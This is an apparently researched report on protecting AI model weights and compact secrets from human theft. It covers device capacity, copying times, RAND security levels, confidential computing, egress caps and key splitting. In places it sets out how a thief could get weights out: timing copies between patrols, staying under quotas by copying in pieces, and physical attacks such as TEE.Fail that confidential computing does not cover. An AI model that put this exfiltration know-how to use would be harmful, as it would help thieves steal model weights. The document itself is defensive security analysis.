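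OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 GB, so the weights of one of the most advanced models of its day would have fit on a memory card released three years earlier. The next table compares GPT-3 with Kimi K3, the largest open model in the previous section.

| | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2026 (Kimi K3) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 2.8 trillion | 16 times |
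| Size at 16 bits | 0.35 TB | 5.6 TB | 16 times |
| Size in the usual or published format | 0.35 TB | 1.56 TB | 4.5 times |
| Largest microSD card in shops | 1 TB | 2 TB | 2 times |

By this comparison, models have therefore grown faster than microSD cards, but quantization has offset most of the difference. GPT-3 would have filled about a third of the largest card of 2020, and Kimi K3 fills a little over three quarters of the largest card today. If the 4 TB card goes on sale soon, Kimi K3 would fill 39 percent of it, almost the same share as GPT-3 in 2020.

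The result depends on which models one picks. In early 2021, Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it would have needed several of the largest microSD cards of the time. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only about 400 billion parameters, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. GPT-3 was also a leading closed model, whereas Kimi K3 is an open one, and the closed models of late 2026 may be considerably larger than Kimi K3. A 10-trillion-parameter model would not fit on a single microSD card even at 4 bits per parameter, but it would fit on three.

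A company therefore can't rely on its models outgrowing pocket-sized storage. Over the past six years, more compact number formats and higher-capacity memory cards have together roughly kept pace with the growth in parameters.

### Suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia

People already move AI data by hand when it is too large to send easily over a network. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives that together held about 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese company that the newspaper didn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center because US export rules made such chips hard to get in China.

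That makes 60 drives holding about 320 TB in total, or a little over 5 TB each. (No hard drive on sale at the time held even 40 TB, so 80 TB cannot be the size of each drive, which would give a total of 4.8 petabytes.) Sending 320 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a month.

The case shows that hundreds of terabytes can travel as airline luggage, though it wasn't theft, because the engineers were carrying their own company's data with its approval. The same data would now fit in far less space, on two of the largest data-center SSDs or on 160 of the highest-capacity microSD cards, which would weigh about 42 grams in total.

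The engineers' return trip is more relevant to weight theft. According to the Journal, they took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the parameters of the model they had trained. These results would have fit on one memory card, unlike the training data, which had required four suitcases.

### What capacity rules out

A site can't rule out any device in the first table as a threat to model weights based on capacity alone. One 2 TB card or phone can hold a good 4-bit copy of a three-trillion-parameter model, and one 8 TB SSD can hold the same model at 16 bits. Full checkpoints generally need a handful of SSDs, a few dozen cards or one data-center drive. Only devices with little storage, such as a 128 GB phone, are clearly too small for most of these files, and even they could carry part of a model on each of several trips. Any device has enough room for a key or a configuration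 file.

Capacity is only the first condition for copying the weights. The thief also needs a usable connection and enough time.

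## Whether the weights can reach the device: access, encryption and copying time

A memory card with room for a frontier model is harmless if nobody can get the model onto it. To copy weights and carry them out of a site, a thief needs all five of these:

1. A readable copy. The weights are unencrypted, or the machine will decrypt them for the person using it.
2. A working connection. The device can connect to a machine that can reach the weights, and that machine accepts it as storage.
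3. Permission to read in bulk. The thief's account can read the whole file, and not just send the model questions.
4. Enough unobserved time. The copy finishes before anyone notices and stops it.
5. A way out. The device leaves the building with the data still on it.

If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

| Missing condition | Example | What the thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copy | The machine has the encrypted file but not the key | Scrambled data |
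| Connection | Staff have filled the USB ports with epoxy | An empty card |
| Bulk reading | The account can only send prompts and receive answers | Some of the model's answers |
| Time | A colleague notices the device after ten minutes at 100 MB/s | 60 GB, or 6 percent of a 1 TB file |
| Way out | Guards find the card at the door | Nothing |

A single administrator may be able to undo several controls by switching a disabled port back on, giving an account more permissions and fetching a decryption key. RAND therefore calls for independent security layers, each of which would still hold if all the others failed. It calls for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A port lock and a file permission controlled by the same administrator would count as only one layer.

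### Requirements for copies, ports and rooms

Each higher level in RAND's 2024 benchmarks removes more of the five conditions. The table lists the main measures that each level adds to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Copies of the weights | Ports and outputs | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL2 | On servers only, with 256-bit encryption and managed keys | Training tells staff never to plug in untrusted devices | Authorized people only, with a log of visitors |
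| WSL3 | In a few centrally managed places; several people approve each new full copy | USB ports reject unapproved devices; nobody can read the weights directly except in an isolated room | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, patrols about every hour, a search for unauthorized devices about every month |
| WSL4 | In physically separate setups, with confidential computing | No usable USB ports; a hardware cap on all outbound links, such as 5 percent of the weights a year | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the setup |
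| WSL5 | On a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof modules | On the isolated network, at most 50 GB a month leaves by all routes combined | Armed guards, nobody working alone, equipment inspections about every week |

A laptop with a copy of the weights fails even the WSL2 requirement. It also meets the first three conditions at once, because the copy is readable, the laptop usually has working ports and the user has permission to open the file. In 2025, Thiergart expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centers.

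The biggest change comes at WSL3, where even authorized users can no longer read the weights directly. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working.

The first is a restricted interface. A user sends text and gets text back, or a researcher fine-tunes the model through functions that never reveal the weights. The security team has to review these functions carefully, because a harmless-looking one can leak the whole model. For example, if a function returns a single weight, someone could copy all of them by calling it enough times.

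The second lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits their output. RAND gives the example of a server that returns 400 KB an hour, which is 3.5 GB a year, or about a third of a percent of a 1 TB model. It also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 50 years to take out a 4-bit copy of a one-trillion-parameter model (0.6 TB), but all 50 together could do it in one year. That is far above the report's suggested ceiling of 1 percent a year, so a site using such quotas also needs a cap on their total.

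The third is an isolated room. Researchers inside can do anything with the weights, but the computers have no outside network connection or working USB or Bluetooth, and no electronic storage may enter or leave. A device ban matters most in a room like this because the weights are readable and the researchers may read them in bulk. Only the disabled ports, the supervision and the checks at the door prevent a theft. RAND limits access to 50 people and warns that it may become harder over time to make sure nobody is carrying digital technology.

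Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, need full access to the weights and don't fit the interfaces these rules permit. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

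### Copying time

The time a copy takes depends on the slowest part of the path from the original file to the device:

copying time = size ÷ slowest rate in the chain

Copying 1 TB at 100 MB/s takes 10,000 seconds (1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB/s), or about 2.8 hours. The table also includes the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a three-trillion-parameter model.

| Slowest rate | 1 TB | 1.8 TB (4 bits) | 6 TB (16 bits) |
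|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MB/s | 9.3 hours | 16.7 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 5 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.7 hours |

The first two rates are typical of memory cards, and the third of a fast external SSD. The network can also limit copying speed. An office workstation that fetches the weights over a 1 Gbit/s network receives at most 125 MB/s, so copying 1 TB to a 1 GB/s SSD takes at least 2.2 hours. A site can therefore slow copying by limiting how fast each account can read the weights, whatever device the person has.

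At 30 MB/s, copying 1 TB takes longer than a normal working day. A visitor with an attentive escort couldn't do it, and an employee would have to leave the device connected overnight or come back to it several times. At 100 MB/s, the copy takes most of an afternoon, which is longer than many escorted visits, but someone who works alone at a desk could manage it. At 1 GB/s, it fits into a lunch break or a routine repair, so an escort has to notice the device when the person connects it.

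These copying times offer little protection where nobody is supervising, because the thief only has to connect the device and collect it later. A device left in a room during the day has plenty of time to copy data overnight, while the room is locked and empty.

Patrols help more against slow copies than fast ones. With one patrol an hour, about nine would pass during a 9.3-hour copy, but a 17-minute copy would usually fall between two patrols. These patrols look for intruders, though, and might miss a small device. A monthly device search at a random time would have only about a 1-in-80 chance of coinciding with a 9.3-hour copy. Such searches are better at finding devices left in place for weeks.

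Logs can partly fill this gap, because reading a terabyte of weights is unusual for most accounts. At WSL3, RAND calls for automatic alerts on unusual amounts of traffic, totaled across all of a user's sessions to catch anyone copying the weights in parts.

### Taking a drive that already contains the weights

Locked ports, account permissions and slow copying don't stop a thief from removing an installed drive that already contains the weights. The thief only needs to reach the drive, get it out of the site and be able to read its contents.

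Encryption at rest prevents a thief from reading stolen weights without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. The protection depends on where the site keeps the key. If it is on another drive in the same server, a thief who takes the whole machine may get both the key and the encrypted weights. At WSL2, RAND requires a separate key management system that never stores keys in plain text.

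Large storage systems also split files across many drives. If a system spreads a 1.8 TB model evenly over 24 drives, each holds 75 GB, or about 4 percent of the model. Splitting protects the weights less than encryption does because the fragments are still readable, and a person with repeated access could collect more of them. RAND cautions that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model, or six drives in this example, might provide dangerous capabilities.

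A single drive can also contain a complete model. A server that runs the model may keep a full copy on its own drives so that it can restart quickly, and one of the largest data-center SSDs could hold more than a hundred copies of a 1.8 TB model. A planner therefore has to know how the site lays out its storage before assuming that a missing drive held only a harmless fragment.

Storage systems usually hold enough redundant data to keep working after losing a drive. On a monitoring screen, a stolen drive may look the same as a failed one, so someone has to check the slot in person.

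### Weights in use and confidential computing

Encryption at rest doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. A GPU can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights must be unencrypted in its memory, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's security features. On an ordinary server, the weights may also pass unencrypted through the main memory and the links between chips. An administrator who controls the server's operating system could copy them from there.

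Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the rest of the server can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips:

1. The main processor (CPU) creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never has.
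2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its link to the CPU. In a machine with several GPUs, it also encrypts the links between them.
3. The CPU and GPU produce signed reports on the hardware and software they are running, a process known as attestation.
4. A remote party checks these reports, and the GPU releases its session keys only if they are valid.

A company can use this to run its model in a building it doesn't control. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the model arrives fully encrypted, and attestation verifies the hardware and software stack. The people who operate the servers never have a readable copy.

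How much the hardware covers depends on its generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares Hopper, NVIDIA's 2022 generation, with Blackwell, its successor:

| Where the weights are | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Compute cores, during calculation | Not encrypted | Not encrypted |

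The entry for Blackwell's memory is the least certain. *Confidential LLM Inference* couldn't test it because no cloud provider yet offered the chips in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also lists GPU memory as protected, but that could mean the memory is isolated from other software rather than encrypted. A buyer worried about physical attacks should ask NVIDIA whether the memory is encrypted. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole rack of chips.

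Physical attack is the main gap. Gu and colleagues say the threat model excludes opening a chip's package to probe its memory or internal connections. They note that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which is more reassuring against an ordinary insider than against a state that can afford to ruin several chips. They also note that much of NVIDIA's system is secret, so outsiders can't easily check it.

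Attacks on a server's main memory can be less drastic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chip designers have given up some resistance to physical attack to protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. In the resulting designs, identical data is still identical after it is scrambled. The TEE.Fail attack exploits this with hardware that intercepts traffic to the memory. The survey concludes that whoever runs the building has to guard the machines, because the signed reports don't reveal physical tampering.

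A technician with the right equipment and enough time has the kind of access that confidential computing doesn't defend against, so a compute hall has to control tools and instruments as well as storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to detect tampering and possibly erase their data in response. They also object that Blackwell relies on the CPU to keep other software out of its memory, and want the accelerator to control this itself.

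Confidential computing also can't help if the approved software can output the weights. RAND would therefore allow only audited, signed code that returns nothing but the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could still extract data by combining several individually harmless operations, and they say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Egress limits

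An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works best against the theft of large files. At 1 megabit per second, 1 TB takes:

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 50 GB a year (5 percent of the file) | 20 years |
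| 400 KB an hour | 285 years |

The strictness of a percentage cap depends on the file size used to calculate it. For a three-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, 5 percent a year is 300 GB. At that rate a thief could take the 4-bit version in six years, or the heavily damaged 1-bit version in 15 months. RAND recommends starting from the 4-bit size and assuming the effective size is at least ten times smaller than that, which would put the cap at about 9 GB a year. Smaller models need their own calculation, since a thief could copy out an 18 GB distilled model in 40 hours at 1 Mbit/s.

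Anthropic has used egress limits since 2025, when it announced them on May 22 along with its Claude Opus 4 model (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). It described them as "preliminary" and as one of more than 100 security controls, which also included a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The longer-term goal was to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed. The announcement gave no figure for the limit. It listed as a side benefit that the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

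Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how useful such limits are. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

A limit on network traffic doesn't slow down someone carrying a drive. Copying 1 TB at 100 MB/s and walking out with it takes about three hours, while sending it over a 1 Mbit/s connection takes more than 700 times as long. A site that tightly caps network traffic therefore makes carrying a drive out the faster route, and has more reason to control ports, drives and doors.

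### Weight enclaves and the media allowed to leave them

The 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds the cap into the hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, so the cap holds even if an attacker takes over the software or nobody notices the attempt. Only tested and signed code may run inside the enclave. The draft doesn't set the cap's value, which it lists as an open question.

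The scheme explicitly assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If that isn't true, the draft calls for other controls. It may well be true for internal research. Plain text takes up roughly 4 bytes per token, so a 1 Mbit/s link could carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest reducing the outgoing data, for example by sending only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning.

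For a large public service, the assumption could fail. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 TB of text, more than twice the size of a 1.8 TB model. If 100 enclaves shared the work equally, each would send 40 GB a day, and a thief using all of one enclave's capacity would have the model in 45 days. Users would notice if their answers stopped, so a careful thief could use only the spare capacity. Even so, a cap that allows this much text protects the weights much less than a research network's cap would.

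The draft requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. This rule could apply often, because the enclaves can't connect directly to one another by network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and mention a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates on physical media daily. A full set of 16-bit updates for a three-trillion-parameter model would be about 6 TB, so staff at such a site would routinely carry terabytes in and out.

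A drive authorized to carry weights off the site needs more protection than most other objects there. By the time it reaches the exit, the site has already read the weights in bulk, copied them to the drive and approved its departure. Only encryption then prevents someone who has the drive from reading the weights, so the key should travel separately. If the site uses a new key for each transfer and destroys every copy once the data has arrived, a lost or stolen drive stays unreadable even if other keys leak later.

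The site also has to know that each drive's contents match the paperwork. A drive approved for experimental results could contain a model, and a guard can't tell by looking at it. Someone other than the carrier should check the contents before they are encrypted, then seal the drive and record its serial number. The receiving site can then confirm that the same drive arrived and report back once the drive has been erased. A drive with little spare capacity is safer than one with room for several extra models.

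RAND takes a stricter approach to media at WSL5. Anything that leaves the isolated network needs approval from several people, and such removals should be rare. The media must be easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For a 1.8 TB model, the limit is 18 GB, which allows an ordinary DVD but rules out a 2 TB memory card. The weights themselves may leave only inside a tamperproof module that can run the model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such module in 2024, whereas encrypted drives are already available.

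The limit of 50 GB a month allows 600 GB a year, enough for a 4-bit copy of a one-trillion-parameter model. The approvals therefore have to catch someone taking the model out piece by piece.

### Data centers that only run finished models

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 security not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a level 5 facility that operators could build with proven technology. The newer design has a narrower purpose, because these data centers only run already-trained models.

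This makes several of the five conditions easier to remove. The software is fixed, so researchers don't need to experiment with the weights on site, and few people have a reason to connect anything to the machines. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A diode can let prompts into a protected area without letting the weights out through the same link. The model's answers still need an outgoing path, which the operator has to control separately.

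The restrictions make the design unsuitable for most commercial AI services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Even there, when drives fail, the operator will have to destroy them on site or guard them on the way out.

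## Which small secrets matter, and what they are worth to a thief

Egress limits and long copying times protect model weights because weights are large. They do little for a secret that fits in a sentence. Compact secrets come in four kinds:

| Kind | Typical size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 50 to 500 bytes | A formula, rule or trick that a person can state in a sentence or two |
| Configuration | 1 to 10 KB | The hyperparameters of a training run, meaning settings such as batch size and learning rate that developers choose in advance |
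| Source code | 100 KB to 2 MB | Thousands to tens of thousands of lines |
| Key or credential | 16 to 100 bytes, or a few KB in some formats | Characters that unlock data or an account |

### Published techniques, counted in bytes

In 2017, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models since. Its central step, attention, calculates how much each token should draw on the others. An engineer could type it on one line:

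`Attention(Q,K,V) = softmax(QK^T/sqrt(d_k))V`

The attention formula is 43 characters, or 43 bytes. Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text. Multiplying Q by K scores every token against every other token. Dividing by sqrt(d_k) keeps the scores in a workable range, softmax turns them into proportions that add up to 1, and V supplies the content to mix in those proportions. A Transformer has other parts, but a good engineer could build a whole one from a page or two of notes.

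The Chinchilla scaling rule is about as short. A company with more computing power (compute) for training has to choose between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 rule from OpenAI favored larger models. In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better rule, which amounts to this:

`When compute grows, scale data and parameters equally.`

That takes 54 bytes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the newer rule cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models at the time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at a factor of 3.7 for 2023. The 3.7 figure assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the older rule, and the paper acknowledges that what many developers actually did is unclear.

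Behind the rule is a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

`L = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta`

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. The formula and its five constants fit in less than 100 bytes, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find them. A thief who got the formula and constants early would have skipped that work.

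Configurations can save a thief the same kind of searching. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used these settings for every model in an experiment:

```
tokenizer: gpt2
vocab_size: 50257
context_length: 2048
batch_tokens: 262144
```

Written this way, they take up 76 bytes, counting line breaks. A large commercial run might need a hundred such lines, or about 2 KB, which still fits on a screen or two. The learning rate isn't in the list because Patel and Han had to search for it. They tried a range of values at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to the best ones.

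The wrong settings can make a good method look useless. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer, at batch sizes above 128. They cite other researchers who found that SGD does almost as well as Adam with the right hyperparameters.

Source code is larger, but an egress limit strict enough to protect weights would hardly delay its theft. At 400 KB an hour, a terabyte of weights would take 285 years to copy out, while a 30,000-line pipeline of about 1.2 MB would take three hours.

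### What makes an insight exposed or valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how exposed an insight is and two that affect how much a thief would want it. The last column shows how they applied to the Chinchilla rule before it was published.

| Property | Question | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | How much does a thief have to take? | One sentence |
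| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Everyone who plans a large training run |
| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | Planning documents, configurations and researchers' memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from the product? | Partly, if the company reveals the size of the model and its dataset |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, hardware and tasks? | Yes, on most large language models |
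| Shelf life | How long until it is obsolete or others find it? | Short, because rivals already knew it |

People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Observability matters for device bans because a camera ban can't protect an idea that customers can infer from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, as an insight that outsiders easily notice. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, so a thief would need someone or something inside the company to get it.

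The RAND team found that valuable secrets are not necessarily easy to defend, which fits the byte counts above. Their example is the attention mechanism, one of the most valuable ideas in the field, which workshop participants said could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some qualities that make an idea valuable, such as being simple and widely applicable, also make it easy to pass on.

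### Stolen weights compared with stolen insights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can immediately run the model on suitable hardware and fine-tune it for other purposes without doing the original research. But the thief gets only one finished model, and the company's next one may soon surpass it.

A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains later, although it doesn't give the thief a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who had stolen this method before it was published could have made each later model easier to use and better at following its developers' intentions. The RAND team therefore considers some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

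That holds only for a thief who has enough compute, data and engineering skill, or who can sell the insight to someone who does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that learned a rival's methods the day a model came out would still have to work out which details matter and would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others hasn't removed their need to experiment. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a gap that large.

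Insights about improving an already trained model are an important exception. Fine-tuning and prompting methods take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them on a model it had downloaded for free. A thief who already had a company's weights could use them too. Site operators who worry about individuals or small groups, as well as rival laboratories, should therefore give these methods extra protection.

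### How much of AI progress comes from portable ideas

Models have improved because of better ideas, better data and much more compute. A thief can easily take the ideas out of a building, and can take some of the data, but not the compute.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate these causes using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They added terms to the Chinchilla formula that make each parameter and each training token count for more every year, and they measured algorithmic progress as the yearly increase that best fits the models' performance. By this measure, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

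The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the eight-month estimate, reports a critic's argument that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. The method also can't identify which ideas produced the gains.

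Gundlach and colleagues removed modern techniques from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most techniques cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, made small models only 7.9 times more efficient. A thief who collected many small tricks would probably gain less than the product of their separate savings.

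Larger gains appeared when the researchers increased the scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier architecture, grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolated to 2023 levels, the gains were:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88 percent of this gain from algorithms on a logarithmic scale. For a small training run, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

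The core ideas behind the two most valuable changes take 43 and 54 bytes to write down. They were easy to carry away, but their value depended on how much compute the user had. Gundlach and colleagues note that such ideas may look modest in small experiments. A company may therefore not know which of its new techniques most needs protection until it has used a lot of compute to test them.

Sources disagree about how far to trust the extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the evidence is conclusive that algorithmic progress has favored large scales. Epoch AI takes this evidence seriously but notes that it extends results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

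Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They caution that good data may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

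Some of the gain from data is also portable. Most of the tested collections are selections from the same public web crawl, so they differ mainly in how their creators filtered it. A thief who stole a filtering method could apply it to the same public text. But to steal data that a company paid people to write or generated with its own models, a thief would have to take the files. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 TB, more than many weight files.

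*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for companies' private advantages in 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, after accounting for compute and release date. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score.

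Microsoft had the highest figure, about 61 times the efficiency of small developers, but a person couldn't photograph everything behind that advantage. The researchers' definition of secret sauce includes high-quality datasets and the use of larger models as teachers. Microsoft's small Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, which may explain much of its score. DeepSeek, which is known for efficient training, had a figure of only 2.3. Even within companies, efficiency varied about 41-fold between models, partly because some were specialized. Knowing a company's methods evidently doesn't guarantee matching its best results.

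Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. The highest in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data at small scale, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times |
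| Gundlach and colleagues | Changes they could identify, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training on text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data; a best guess | 10 times (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level of performance | 60 times |

By some estimates, the cost of running models also falls about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreement with the estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is misleading and that the savings in running models come mostly from distillation. If so, a thief who knew the general technique would still need a strong model to distill from.

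### Amodei's $100 million secrets

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of AI companies' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking the US government to help protect companies from industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the secrets' value, but the figure is plausible. The Chinchilla rule fits in one sentence, and if it cuts compute by a factor of two to four, it saves $100 million to $150 million on a training run that would have cost $200 million.

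The main counterargument is that ideas don't stay secret for long. Epoch AI says they spread through gossip, researchers changing jobs, and rivals working out how to do what they know is possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that the leading companies hire from the same small pool of researchers.

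Buck thinks AI companies have few secrets that give them much of an advantage, partly because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. Buck guesses that working at a leading company would be as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But that guess is about information useful for making AI safe, and a competitor might value training secrets more highly. Some secrets have also lasted longer, such as o1, which Buck says OpenAI kept secret for about ten months.

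Even a short-lived secret can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a thief could get all the training efficiency improvements the field will make over the next 2.5 months. If efficiency triples each year, those improvements would reduce the compute needed for a given result by about 20 percent, saving $200 million on a $1 billion training run. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, they would save about $380 million. This is only an illustration, and it combines the value of many ideas, but it shows why a company might spend heavily to protect an idea for a few months and why it can relax that protection once the idea is public.

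### Keys and the copies they unlock

The value of a 256-bit key depends only on what it unlocks. Ideas lose value as other people discover them, but nobody will independently discover a key that long.

If a thief already has an encrypted 1.8 TB model, perhaps on a failed drive that was never shredded, the 32-byte key would decrypt data 56 billion times its own size. One person could remove the drive this year, and another could copy down the key next year. Finding no storage device on the second person in an exit search therefore doesn't rule out the theft of a whole model.

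Stolen passwords and access tokens are easier to deal with because the site can cancel them. A decryption key will still open an encrypted copy that has already left the site, even if the site re-encrypts its own files with a new key. The site therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key or protect it for as long as the model is worth stealing. Losing an encrypted drive makes its key more valuable to a thief, so staff should report the loss even though the drive is unreadable without the key.

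Large sites often arrange keys in layers. Each drive or file has its own data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The site can then store the encrypted data keys next to the data and concentrate on guarding the master key. But a thief with the master key and the encrypted data keys can decrypt everything those keys protect.

### Split keys and hardware key stores

A site can divide a key so that no single person has enough to use it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this that lets any chosen number of holders restore the key. A small example, in which any two of three people can recover the secret number 7, uses a straight line:

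1. Choose a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. Do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
2. Give each person one point on the line. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the values of y are 10, 2 and 5.
3. To recover the secret, two people combine their points. From the first two, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first point gives 10 − 3 = 7.

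One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that point. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key, and use a curve when recovery should take three or more people. If recovery requires fewer than all the holders, the site can still open its files when one of them loses a share.

Each share is about as long as the key, so it is just as easy to photograph or write down. Splitting the key protects it because a thief must get shares from several people. The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the complete key then exists on one machine. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder's device use its share to do part of the decryption, so the full key never exists in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include multiparty threshold cryptography at ISL3,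 among the measures for protecting software and supply chains. At ISL4, they also require at least two people to take part in any access to highly sensitive insights.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them internally. In a layered system, a server sends it an encrypted data key, and the module decrypts that key without revealing the master key. Staff never need to see the master key, so it doesn't appear on a screen that someone could photograph.

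The module doesn't remove every small secret, because the data key it returns to the server is also only 32 bytes long. A site can limit the damage by using a different data key for each drive, logging every request and requiring a second person's approval for unusual ones. With confidential computing, it can also release data keys only to hardware and software that have passed attestation.

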